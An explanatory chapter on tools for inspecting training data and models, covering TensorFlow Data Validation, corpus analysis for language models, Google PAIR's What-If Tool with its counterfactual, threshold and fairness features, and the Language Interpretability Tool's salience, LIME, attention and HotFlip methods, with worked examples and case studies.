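Overview handles large data sets better because the browser needs only the summary statistics. Google's basic code for calculating them works only if the data fits in one computer's memory, but other programs can spread the work over many machines. Google did this in TensorFlow Data Validation, which analysed petabytes of the company's data every day. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018) states that data sets in practice were too large for people to inspect by hand.

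Their software uses Overview as its display but also checks data automatically. It infers a schema, a list of what each column should contain, from the training data and reports any new data that doesn't match it. If the schema listed the census labels without full stops, the software should give a warning about the test file. A developer then decides whether to fix the data or update the schema, since a new value may be legitimate.

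### Inspecting data for language models

Large language models learn mostly from continuous text, which has few ready-made columns to plot, and the datasets are far too large to draw. Researchers therefore count, search and group the text, and increasingly use other language models to analyze samples of it.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced sixteen analyses built on counting and searching, and applied them to ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. A person scrolling through such a collection would easily miss the duplicates, because two copies may be millions of documents apart.

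Search has since become very fast. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a program that finds exact matches and passages with similar wording. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 95% of searches for similar wording took less than 0.28 seconds. *TokenSmith* (2025) combines search with tools for editing a training set, so a researcher can trace a model's odd behaviour to particular passages and change them. Users still need some idea of what to search for.

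Grouping similar documents can turn up things that nobody thought to search for. Daniel Smilkov, who had built the Embedding Projector, and Nikhil Thorat left Google and founded Lilac, whose software groups text documents this way. Databricks bought the company in March 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Databricks acquires AI dataset management startup Lilac*). Lilac's documentation gives an example in which language models sorted 4.3 million documents into 36,000 titled clusters. A person can browse the titles, though the list is still long.

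In the newest work, a language model looks for the faults itself. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) has a model read samples of training text and add any new quality problems to a running list. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tested a similar idea more thoroughly on 26.5 million Slovak web documents from FineWeb2, a public collection for training language models. They gave an AI agent tools for counting and sampling but no list of faults to look for, and limited it to reading 300 documents per run. For each fault it found, the agent had to write a rule that picks out the affected documents.

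Three runs, each costing less than $3, produced seven such rules. The largest fault was a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents, 5.3% of the collection, which had passed FineWeb2's filters. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing where they came from, and the labels supported six of the seven rules. Once written, the rules could check the entire collection in 0.7 seconds without a language model.

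Simple sampling found faults at least as well as the agent did. The researchers also gave the same model, without tools, 300 documents at a time, selected by a fixed method. When they selected documents that FineWeb2's language detector was unsure about, the model wrote four rules that the human labels supported, at a cost of $1.03. No run of the agent produced more than three such rules. The agent had the advantage of measuring how common each fault was across the whole collection, which the researchers otherwise had to do themselves.

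A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 from the content farm, so a Slovak speaker skimming the sample would probably have noticed the farm too. Random sampling is less likely to catch rare faults. The sample of uncertain documents also led the model to a group of 1,717 spam pages, and a random sample of 300 would have only about a 2% chance of including one of them. Šuppa and colleagues did not measure how many faults none of the methods found.

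## The What-If Tool and hypothetical inputs

PAIR released the What-If Tool in September 2018 to show what a model would have predicted if a record had been slightly different. Facets displays the records in a data set but can't show this. The user loads a trained model and some examples into the What-If Tool, edits an example and runs the model again. The tool can also find a similar example that received a different prediction, chart how the prediction varies with one input feature, and compare errors between groups.

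### Working from outside the model

Wexler and colleagues built the tool for black-box probing, so users only have to connect it to a model and some data. In TensorBoard, a dashboard for TensorFlow users, they enter the address of a running model and the location of a data file, as TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* explains. Python programmers can connect other kinds of model by writing a short function. According to Google PAIR's *What-If Tool*, users can also load a table that already includes a model's predictions, but they can't edit anything because there is no model to rerun.

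The first prototype did little more than let users edit an example and see the new prediction. The team developed it over 15 months of trials. They recruited four teams and eight individuals inside Google who were already building models with TensorFlow. The participants loaded their own models and data, thought aloud while exploring, and then used the prototype in their daily work for two or three weeks before an interview. After the public release, the team watched five beginners try the tool on their own data, and more than 70 people came to an open workshop at Harvard.

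Wexler and colleagues identified five user needs from the trials. Users wanted to test many ideas with little code, and to use several kinds of chart to form and check explanations of a model's behaviour. They wanted answers to hypothetical questions without access to the model's internals. They also wanted to compare performance across groups defined by more than one property, and to try possible improvements, such as a different threshold, before retraining the model. The paper links the interest in combined properties to an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that three commercial image classifiers performed worst on darker-skinned women.

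A black-box tool can show that a prediction changes when an input changes, but not what happened inside the model. PAIR loosened this restriction slightly in November 2019 by letting the What-If Tool display attributions, numbers that estimate how much each input feature influenced a prediction. Some methods of calculating attributions need access to the model's internals, so the user has to supply those numbers from outside the tool.

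### One person's capital gain

For the census demonstration, Wexler and colleagues compared a multilayer neural network with a simple linear classifier, both of which predicted income. They loaded test data on 500 people and picked one person for whom the linear classifier predicted a high income and the neural network predicted a low one.

The person had a capital gain, a profit from selling something such as shares, of $3,411. The network's score for high income was 0.336. Wexler and colleagues changed the capital gain to $20,000, and nothing else, and ran the models again. The network's score rose to 0.991, so both models now predicted a high income. Most people would expect this, since the rich tend to have larger capital gains.

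The tool's next result seemed to contradict the earlier one, in which raising a person's capital gain led the network to predict a high income. The tool found the person's nearest counterfactual, which Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* defines as the most similar example that the model puts in a different category. (For a model that predicts a number, it is the most similar example whose prediction differs by more than a set amount.) The counterfactual was a slightly younger person who worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. The network predicted a high income for this person despite the lower capital gain.

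Both results make sense if the score falls before it rises. A partial dependence plot can check this. The tool takes one example, sets one input feature to a series of values, leaves the other features fixed and charts the model's score each time. For a numeric feature it uses ten equally spaced values between the smallest and largest in the data, and for a category it uses the most common values. There is also a global version, which gives every example the same value v for the feature and averages the scores:

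average score at v = (1/n) Σ f(example i with the feature set to v)

where f is the model and n is the number of examples.

The linear classifier's score rose steadily with capital gain. The network's score was lower for a small gain than for none, then rose for large gains. Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots*, which uses the same two types of model, describes the network's score as falling between $0 and $3,000. The person with a gain of $3,411 was therefore near the bottom of a dip, and either increasing or decreasing the gain would raise the score.

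About 90% of the people in the data have no capital gain. Google PAIR suggests that the network treats zero as a special value that carries no information about income, but treats a small gain as a sign of low income. A linear classifier can't make this distinction because its single weight for capital gain pushes the score the same way at every value. PAIR's explanation is plausible, but the plot only shows the dip, which isn't enough to test it.

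A user could easily have missed the dip. Capital gains in the census data go up to $100,000, so the first two of ten equally spaced values would be $0 and $11,111, which lie on either side of the dip. The tool lets users choose a narrower range, but they need a good reason to do so, such as the odd counterfactual.

Global plots can hide effects as well. If a higher feature value raises the score for half the examples and lowers it equally for the other half, the average is a flat line. Both kinds of plot also include scores for people who hardly exist, such as a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. The training data contains few or no such people, so the model's score for her means very little.

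Sometimes the plot exposes a weakness in the model. In Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a linear classifier's score keeps rising with age up to 72, although many people's incomes drop when they retire. The model can't represent a rise followed by a fall.

### How the tool measures similarity

To find a nearest counterfactual, the tool has to decide how different two examples are. For each input feature j, it calculates a distance d_j between the two values a_j and b_j:

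- for numbers, d_j = |a_j − b_j| / σ_j, where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation across the data set
- for categories, d_j = 0 if the values are the same, and otherwise d_j = Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of examples with value c

The sum Σ p_c² is the chance that two examples picked at random have the same value. The tool then combines the distances in one of two ways:

L1 distance = Σ d_j

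L2 distance = √(Σ d_j²)

Ana and Ben are two invented people in a file with four input features. The standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 hours for weekly hours. Private employers account for 70% of people, the government for 20% and self-employment for 10%, so the distance for different types of employer is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The ten occupations are equally common, so the distance for different occupations is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

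| Input feature | Ana | Ben | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 49 | 7 / 14 = 0.5 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 46 | 6 / 12 = 0.5 |
| Employer | Private | Government | 0.54 |
| Occupation | Clerk | Sales | 0.1 |

The L1 distance between Ana and Ben is 1.64. The L2 distance is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.01), or about 0.9. Clara is 56 but otherwise identical to Ana, and her distance from Ana is exactly 1 by either measure. If the model predicts a low income for Ana and a high one for both Ben and Clara, the nearest counterfactual is Clara under L1 and Ben under L2, because squaring gives one large difference more weight than several smaller ones.

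L1 distance is the default because Wexler and colleagues thought non-experts would find it more intuitive. They added L2 because early users asked for it. Since version 1.4, programmers have also been able to write their own distance function (Wexler, 2019, *What-If Tool 1.4 released*).

The rule for categories has the odd effect that a mismatch counts for less when a category has more values. In this example, a different employer counts as much as an age difference of seven and a half years, while a different occupation counts as much as a difference of 17 months. With 1,000 equally common values, a mismatch would add only 0.001 to the distance. Gower's distance, a common alternative, counts every mismatch between categories the same. Neither rule is correct for all purposes, but the choice can change which person the tool shows.

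### Neither a cause nor advice

Users can easily mistake a nearest counterfactual for an explanation. In Google PAIR's walkthrough, a 42-year-old has a score of 0.472, just under the threshold of 0.5. The nearest counterfactual is slightly older and has a different occupation, so the user can't tell from this comparison alone whether the age, the occupation or both made the difference. Changing only the age in the record to 48 raises the score to 0.510, so a change of age is enough to cross the threshold.

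Even that edit only shows how the model responds. In real life, a person who changes occupation may also work different hours and move to another kind of employer, but the edited record keeps the old values for both. Wexler and colleagues note that the word "counterfactual" can cause confusion. They took it from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, whereas in Judea Pearl's work on causation it refers to what would have happened to the same person under other circumstances. Answering Pearl's question requires assumptions about what causes what, which the What-If Tool does not include.

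The results can be absurd as advice. The person with the $3,411 capital gain can't become younger, and giving up the gain probably wouldn't raise their salary. Medical researchers have raised the same problem with counterfactual explanations in general. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) requires any suggested change to a patient's measurements to be physiologically plausible and to preserve legitimate correlations between them. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* (2026) warns that people can't directly change some things, but one of its examples includes an increase in the patient's age.

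An advantage of the What-If Tool's approach is that its counterfactuals are records from the loaded data, so each combination of values exists at least once. But the tool can only choose among those records. With another 500 people from the census file, the nearest counterfactual would probably have been someone else.

### Setting the threshold

The tool can also help users decide where to put the threshold. A false positive here is a person with a low income whom the model labels as high, and a false negative is the reverse. The user enters a cost ratio, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, and the tool looks for the threshold with the lowest total:

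total cost = cost ratio × false positives + false negatives

Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* gives the example of a model that decides which hospital patients need intensive care. A false negative may endanger a life and a false positive wastes money, so the cost ratio of false positives to false negatives should probably be below 1.

In the census walkthrough, a ratio of 1 gave a threshold of 0.40 and a ratio of 2 gave 0.77. In theory, if the scores were exact probabilities, the thresholds would be 0.5 and 0.67. Labelling someone with probability p of a high income as "high" would produce an average loss of (1 − p) × ratio, and labelling them "low" would produce an average loss of p. The theoretical threshold is the point where these losses are equal, p = ratio / (1 + ratio).

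The tool searches for the threshold that works best on the loaded examples, without assuming that the scores are probabilities, so the result also depends on who is in the sample. In the walkthrough, the classifier was right about 82% of the time at both 0.40 and 0.5, which suggests that the exact position of the best threshold mattered little. Google PAIR recommends checking the threshold on a larger test set.

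### Five kinds of fairness

When a user splits the data into groups, the tool can give each group its own threshold, using one of five strategies. In *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay he wrote as PAIR's writer-in-residence, Weinberger presents the strategies as the positions of five experts who disagree about what would be fair to men and women applying for loans.

An invented example shows how the strategies differ. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 60 people from group A, of whom 48 would repay. In the table, group A's threshold stays at 0.5 while group B's falls.

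| Strategy | Threshold for B | Approved in B | Would repay | Share of good payers approved | Share of approvals repaid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.50 | 20 | 16 | 53% | 80% | 82% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.30 | 40 | 24 | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Equal accuracy | 0.25 | 44 | 25 | 83% | 57% | 76% |
| Demographic parity | 0.10 | 60 | 27 | 90% | 45% | 64% |
| *Group A, for comparison* | *0.50* | *60* | *48* | *80%* | *80%* | *76%* |

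With a single threshold, the lender turns away nearly half of group B's good payers but only a fifth of group A's. Equal opportunity raises the share of group B's good payers who get loans to 80%. The lender was already judging group B more accurately than group A, so it reaches equal accuracy by making six more mistakes about group B. Under demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups, 33 of the 60 loans to group B go bad.

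The remaining strategy, group thresholds, picks the lowest-cost threshold for each group. If both kinds of error have the same cost and 0.5 is the best threshold for each group, this strategy gives the same result as the single threshold.

The tool adjusts both groups' thresholds at once. For demographic parity, it tries every threshold from 0 to 1 for the first group in steps of 0.01, finds the threshold for the second group that gives the closest approval rate, and keeps the pair with the lowest cost. In the census walkthrough, the classifier at first predicted a high income for 28% of men and 10% of women. The tool reached parity, at 16% each, with thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women.

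About 3,300 of the 5,000 people in that test set were men, so the number of people with a high-income prediction fell from roughly 1,100 to 800. Parity allows this drop because it requires equal rates without setting their level. Separate thresholds also hold the two groups to different standards, an objection raised in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive loan example from Google Research.

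### What "equal opportunity" means

Wexler and colleagues define equal opportunity differently from the paper they cite for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require that

Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

These are the groups' true positive rates, or the shares of good payers who get a loan. The What-If Tool paper instead asks for similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model predicts as positive:

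Pr(would repay | approved, group A) = Pr(would repay | approved, group B)

This second quantity, called precision, can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the loan example, precision is 80% in both groups at the single threshold of 0.5, so by the wording in the tool's paper, the lender would already offer equal opportunity, even though it refuses 14 of group B's 30 good payers. At 0.30, the true positive rates match, as Hardt and colleagues require, but precision is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

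The wording is probably a slip. Elsewhere in the paper, Wexler and colleagues worry about groups with lower true positive rates, and Google Research's loan example defines equal opportunity among people who would pay back a loan. Weinberger also starts with the definition in Hardt and colleagues' paper, but he later describes the strategy as making the system wrong about its approvals equally often for men and women, which again means equal precision. Anyone who relies on this setting should calculate both precision and the true positive rate from the tables of correct and incorrect predictions the tool displays for each group.

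Hardt and colleagues preferred their definition, equal opportunity, to demographic parity for two reasons. Parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. It can also forbid perfect predictions. If two groups are the same size, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay, a lender who knew exactly who they were would approve only those people. Equal opportunity allows this, but parity doesn't because the approval rates differ.

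Their criterion uses only the prediction, the true outcome and the group, and they prove that no test of this kind can distinguish certain situations that people might judge very differently. They also set aside the random error from small samples. That error matters in the What-If Tool's demonstration, where 161 of the 500 people were women and only 18 of them had high incomes. If one of the 18 crosses the threshold, the women's true positive rate changes by more than five percentage points.

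Version 1.4 of the What-If Tool sometimes calculated the right thresholds but applied them to the wrong groups. Wexler announced a fix on 4 October 2019, four days after announcing the release.

### Three case studies

Wexler and colleagues describe three cases in which people using the tool found something unexpected. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples into the tool to study how each input feature affected the number predicted by a model already in use. One feature should have mattered a lot, but its partial dependence plot was completely flat for every example the researcher checked.

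The researcher looked through the code and traced the flat plot to a bug. For some time, the bug had kept the feature from reaching the model when it made predictions in real use, although the model had been trained with it. A flat plot can also mean that a model has learned to ignore the feature. Opposite effects cancelling out in an average couldn't explain this flat line, because the researcher had looked at a separate plot for each example.

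The next case involved two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier reading and the time since then. A software engineer noticed that the older version's predictions were almost always higher, and plotted the training data for both versions. In the older version's data, the value to be predicted was nearly always higher than the first reading, which wasn't true of the newer data. The cause was a bug that swapped the first and last readings.

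Ordinary testing had missed this because the same faulty code had prepared both the training data and the test data, so the model scored well at predicting the wrong thing. In the engineer's words, it "was just solving a different problem". The second version was important to the discovery because the engineer could compare it with the first.

In the third case, MIT students studied more than 150,000 records of stops by Boston police between 2011 and 2015. They trained a linear classifier on a sample of the records to predict whether officers had frisked or searched the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's identity. The students hadn't planned to look closely at the officers, but for many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer and the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered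 most, though age, gender and race also mattered.

The tool's distance formula makes that ranking less certain. A different officer would add only 0.001 to the distance if 1,000 officers had each made the same number of stops, while a different gender would add 0.82 if 90% of the people stopped were men. So among stops with the opposite prediction, the tool would tend to show one by another officer before one that differed in gender. The students also focused on stops with scores near 0.5, where a small change in almost any input can flip the prediction. They had good evidence that the officer's identity affected their model, but counting nearest counterfactuals is a poor way to compare its influence with that of race.

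They also used the tool's fairness strategies and found that, under equal opportunity, Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one. This result is hard to interpret. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a desirable outcome, such as a loan, and a true answer, such as whether the person repaid it. Here the positive outcome was being frisked, and the "true" answer was what the officer had done. Equal true positive rates would mean that the model reproduced the officers' decisions to frisk equally well for each group, but they wouldn't show whether those decisions were justified.

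The first two cases are the stronger evidence because each led to the discovery of a bug in the code, which people could confirm without the tool. But the tool's creators selected all three cases, had no comparison group using other methods, and don't report how often users searched and found nothing. A short script that varied each input feature and checked whether the prediction changed would also have exposed the missing feature.

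The 2018 launch post adds little. Wexler and colleagues mention a Google team that found its model was ignoring a feature, which may well be the first case again. Another team sorted its examples from best to worst performance and noticed patterns in the ones its model handled badly. Wexler and colleagues also introduce a smile detector that they deliberately trained without pictures from one part of the population. Users can look for the resulting bias, but the developers already knew it was there.

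There are few independent accounts of people using the tool to find faults in models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists an April 2023 use case about bugs in a health care model, but it resembles Google's own example, and the OECD doesn't vet its entries. On the tool's public discussion list, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, the 30 most recent conversations are mostly release announcements and questions about installation, error messages and unsupported models. People outside Google clearly tried the tool, but this doesn't show how much they learned from it. User studies of fairness toolkits and other interpretability tools give more direct evidence.

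### Size and interactivity

The tool keeps its data in the browser's memory. This helps people who aren't allowed to send sensitive records to another server, but it limits how much they can load. Wexler and colleagues estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 rows with 10 to 100 input features each, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. *WIT 1.8.0 launched* (Wexler, 2021) announced a tenfold increase, to hundreds of thousands of rows for simple tables.

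Running the model can take a long time even when the data fits. A global partial dependence plot for one numeric feature needs ten predictions per example, or 50,000 for the 5,000 people in the census walkthrough. The performance view can divide the data by at most two features at once, which also limits comparisons between groups.

In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the points on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing and the tool became slower to respond, although designers usually favour this kind of direct link and TensorFlow Playground had been built around it. The team replaced the points in that view with tables of errors and a curve showing the true and false positive rates at each threshold. Users much preferred the simpler display.

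## The Language Interpretability Tool and errors in text models

PAIR released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) in 2020 for models that work with text. The What-If Tool needs a table of input features, which a film review doesn't have. A review contains no number that a user could raise in ten equal steps, and no standard deviation for measuring how far it is from another review. The What-If Tool also handles only outputs that are categories or numbers, while a text model can produce a summary, a translation or a set of links between words.

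Wexler and Tenney (2020) pointed out in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that researchers already had many methods for studying text models, but each often needed its own software. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that switching tools or adapting a method from research code could take days. LIT therefore lets users explain a single prediction, measure performance on slices of the data, and generate altered inputs, all on one web page. If a user selects a cluster in LIT's version of the Embedding Projector, LIT recalculates the table of metrics for those sentences alone. If the user edits a sentence, the new prediction appears beside the old one.

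This combination matters because people usually generalize from the one prediction they have looked at, and *ExSum* (2022) argues that they always do. If a display shades the exclamation mark in one positive review, they conclude that the model relies on exclamation marks everywhere. A LIT user can check this by finding all the reviews with exclamation marks, or by deleting the marks and running the model again.

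### Declared types

Whoever connects a model or data set to LIT writes a short list of its fields and their types in Python. Each module uses this list to determine whether it can run and on which fields. LIT works this way because text models vary too much for the designers to have written a separate display for each kind.

Tenney and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether one sentence implies another. The data set's specification lists two pieces of text and a label. The model's specification lists the two pieces of text as inputs and a probability for each category as output. The module that calculates accuracy searches the model's outputs for a field of probabilities, reads the category names attached to it, and uses its "parent" entry to find the column with the correct answers, so it doesn't have to be programmed for this particular task.

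The more a model returns, the more LIT can display, as PAIR's *Components and Features* explains:

| What the model returns | Declared type | What becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each category | MulticlassPreds | Accuracy, confusion matrix, LIME |
| One embedding for each example | Embeddings | A map of the data set |
| Tokens and their gradients | Tokens, TokenGradients | Gradient salience |
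| Attention weights | AttentionHeads | Attention display |

LIT relies on the user's code to calculate gradients and extract attention weights. This lets it work with almost any model that Python can call, but white-box methods take more effort to set up. As with the What-If Tool, users can load precomputed predictions instead of a model, but then they can't run LIME or test edited inputs.

### Salience from gradients

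A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly. Words can't change slightly, but their embeddings can. A text model first splits a sentence into tokens and looks up an embedding x_i for each token i. The user's code then calculates the gradient g_i, which has one entry for each dimension of the embedding. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), which Tenney and colleagues cite for this method, justifies it by treating the model as approximately linear near the sentence in question:

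score after a small change ≈ score + Σ g_i · (change in x_i)

A salience map needs one number for each token, and LIT offers two simple ways to get it:

gradient norm = |g_i|, the length of the gradient

gradient-dot-input = x_i · g_i

Suppose a sentiment model uses two-dimensional embeddings, and the gradients are those of its score for "positive" before it converts the score to a probability. The numbers are invented:

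| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient-dot-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (1, 2) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| plot | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 |

Gradient norm rates "plot" as twice as important as "dull", while gradient-dot-input gives "plot" no influence and shows that "dull" lowers the review's positive score. Gradient norm measures how sensitive the score is to any small change in a token's embedding, whereas gradient-dot-input estimates how much the token's actual embedding contributes to the score. Gradient-dot-input also shows whether a token raises or lowers the score. The version in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, loses this information because it takes the absolute value.

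Both methods can miss an important word. For example, a unit inside the model might detect the word "dreadful" and output 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 5 when the word is present and z = 0 when it is absent. At z = 5 the output is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.0066, so the gradient makes the word look unimportant, even though removing it would lower the output to 0.5. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text* calls this gradient saturation and warns that there is no simple way to tell a saturated token from an irrelevant one.

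Integrated gradients, a third method in LIT, reduces the problem. It calculates gradients at 5 to 100 points between a baseline, typically an embedding of all zeros, and the real embedding, then multiplies their average by the difference between the two embeddings. For the hypothetical unit, gradient-dot-input would give 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03, while integrated gradients would give about 0.49, the full difference between 0.993 and 0.5. Integrated gradients is slower, and the model has to accept altered embeddings as input.

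### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier's predictions by fitting a simpler model around each one. For text, LIT runs the model on many copies of the sentence, each with random words removed or masked. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's score based on which words remain, and uses each word's weight as its salience.

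Here are invented scores for the phrase "not bad":

| Words present | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.7 |
| not | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 |

LIME normally gives more weight to copies close to the original, but suppose all four count equally. The average score is 0.5 with "not" and 0.3 without it, so "not" gets a weight of 0.2. The average is 0.4 both with and without "bad", so "bad" gets a weight of zero, even though deleting it from the full phrase lowers the score by 0.4. A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each word, so it can't represent negation, where one word reverses the effect of another.

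LIME can expose faults that don't show up in a model's accuracy. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on a quirk of the data set that wouldn't help it classify other documents.

The explanations vary, too. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, and LIME samples only some of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users not to overlook the uncertainty the process introduces. PAIR notes that the results are noisier for longer texts, and that using more samples reduces the noise but takes longer.

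### Attention displays

Many of LIT's demonstrations use BERT, a transformer language model from Google. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix in information from the other tokens. LIT displays these weights for each head, so a user can see, for example, whether a head gives "film" a large weight when updating "it".

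A large attention weight shows that a head drew heavily on a token, but not what information moved or whether later layers used it. There are also many weights to inspect, since the basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each and produces 57,600 weights for a sentence of 20 tokens.

### Generating altered inputs

Users can edit a sentence by hand or have a generator alter many at once. The simplest generators scramble the order of the words or make a fixed substitution, such as "terrible" for "great". Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. A good sentiment model should change its prediction when "terrible" replaces "great" but keep it after a paraphrase. The user therefore has to decide the right label for each new sentence, and LIT lets them correct the labels before adding the sentences to the data.

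HotFlip looks for substitutions that change the prediction. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed it in *HotFlip* for single characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the same formula for whole words. In terms of embeddings, replacing word a with word b at position i should change the score by about

(x_b − x_a) · g_i

In the earlier example, "dull" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (−0.3, −0.4). If "lively" has the embedding (−1, 1), the difference is (−2, −1), and the formula predicts that the positive score will rise by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing every substitution directly would take about 600,000 model runs. HotFlip can rank them all after one run and one calculation of the gradients. The ranking is only an estimate, because gradients are accurate for small changes and replacing a word is a much larger change.

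Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news stories by subject. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the prediction from world news (57% probability) to science and technology (95%). Their most thorough search, which could alter up to a tenth of the characters, made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong answer more than 90% of the time. Human readers' median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the altered text. Training the classifier on altered text cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

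Attacking whole words proved much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change a sentiment prediction, so a changed prediction doesn't reveal a fault. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. PAIR describes LIT's version as a search for the smallest token substitutions that change the prediction. Users have to check for themselves whether the meaning also changed. A related generator, Ablation Flip, deletes tokens instead of replacing them and works without gradients.

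### "Not" in film reviews

Tenney and colleagues first tested how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They found 56 sentences containing the word "not" in a standard set of sentences from film reviews, and the classifier got all of them right.

The sample is so small that a classifier that misjudged 5% of such sentences would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. The tested classifier could also have done well merely by treating "not" as another negative word, which would often have given the right answer if most of the 56 reviews were negative.

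Tenney and colleagues examined the classifier's prediction for the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, but this would also happen if the classifier treated "not" as a negative word. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" was more informative. The classifier gave "not the worst" a mildly positive score, whereas one that simply added up negative words would probably have classified the sentence as negative.

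The edits showed that the classifier's response to "not" in this sentence depended on the words that followed. They only suggest that it handles negation well in general, because both edits were to one sentence and the search left out words such as "never" and "hardly". A stronger test would be to make similar edits to all 56 sentences and have a person label the results.

In the launch post, Wexler and Tenney show a misclassified review in which the word "laughable" seems to push the score towards positive. This is plausible, because a model might associate laughing with good comedies, but they don't report deleting the word to see whether the prediction changed.

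### Pronouns and occupations

The paper's best evidence of a fault comes from a coreference model, which decides which words refer to the same person or thing. Tenney and colleagues tested the model on Winogender, a data set of 120 sentence templates designed to explore gender bias. Each template comes in versions that differ only in the pronoun. PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference* gives the example "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." The pronoun refers to the customer whether it is "he" or "she", but the model tended to link "he" to the technician.

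To check whether this was a pattern, Tenney and colleagues used US labour statistics to select occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers were women. They then split the results by pronoun and by the correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. PAIR's tutorial reports 91% and 37% for the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference. The tutorial gives the model's overall accuracy as about 63%, which doesn't show the gap between male and female pronouns.

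Neither account gives the number of sentences in the slice. PAIR says that the male and female pronouns appeared in exactly the same contexts, so the two groups were probably the same size. If so, the smallest size that fits both of the paper's figures is 24 sentences for each pronoun, with 20 right for male pronouns and 9 (37.5%) for female ones. If that is the actual size and the sentences can be treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the gap is 21 to 70 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

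The sentences differ only in their pronouns, so the pronoun must have caused the difference in the model's answers. It is less certain that the model had learned stereotypes about particular occupations. A model that linked "he" more readily than "she" to every occupation, including nursing, would produce the same gap. Tenney and colleagues could have separated these explanations by selecting occupations with mostly female workers, but they report no figures for those occupations. The comparison also does not show which training text, if any, taught the model this association.

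A short script could have calculated both percentages, and Winogender's templates already isolated the effect of the pronoun. But LIT let a user notice one odd pair of sentences and measure the wider pattern within minutes, without writing code for the comparison.

### An error in a summary

In the remaining case, Tenney and colleagues tried to trace an error to the training data. They used T5, a Google model that generates text, to summarize news articles. They sorted the summaries by similarity to human-written ones and chose one with a middling score. That summary stated that the cricketer Alastair Cook had lost the captaincy to a "former captain". According to PAIR's *Debugging a Text Generator*, the article named his successor as Eoin Morgan, who wasn't a former captain.

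LIT showed that the model gave the token "by" a probability of 28.7% just before the summary named the successor. Tenney and colleagues considered this high. A correct summary could also have said that Cook was replaced "by Eoin Morgan", so "by" isn't the mistake, and the probability of the next word, "former", would have been more useful.

They then used embeddings from the model to retrieve the 25 most similar examples from its training data. The word "captain" appeared 34 times in these examples, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. PAIR's tutorial also lists two occurrences of "by former". Tenney and colleagues concluded that the training data had given the model a strong tendency towards the wrong phrase.

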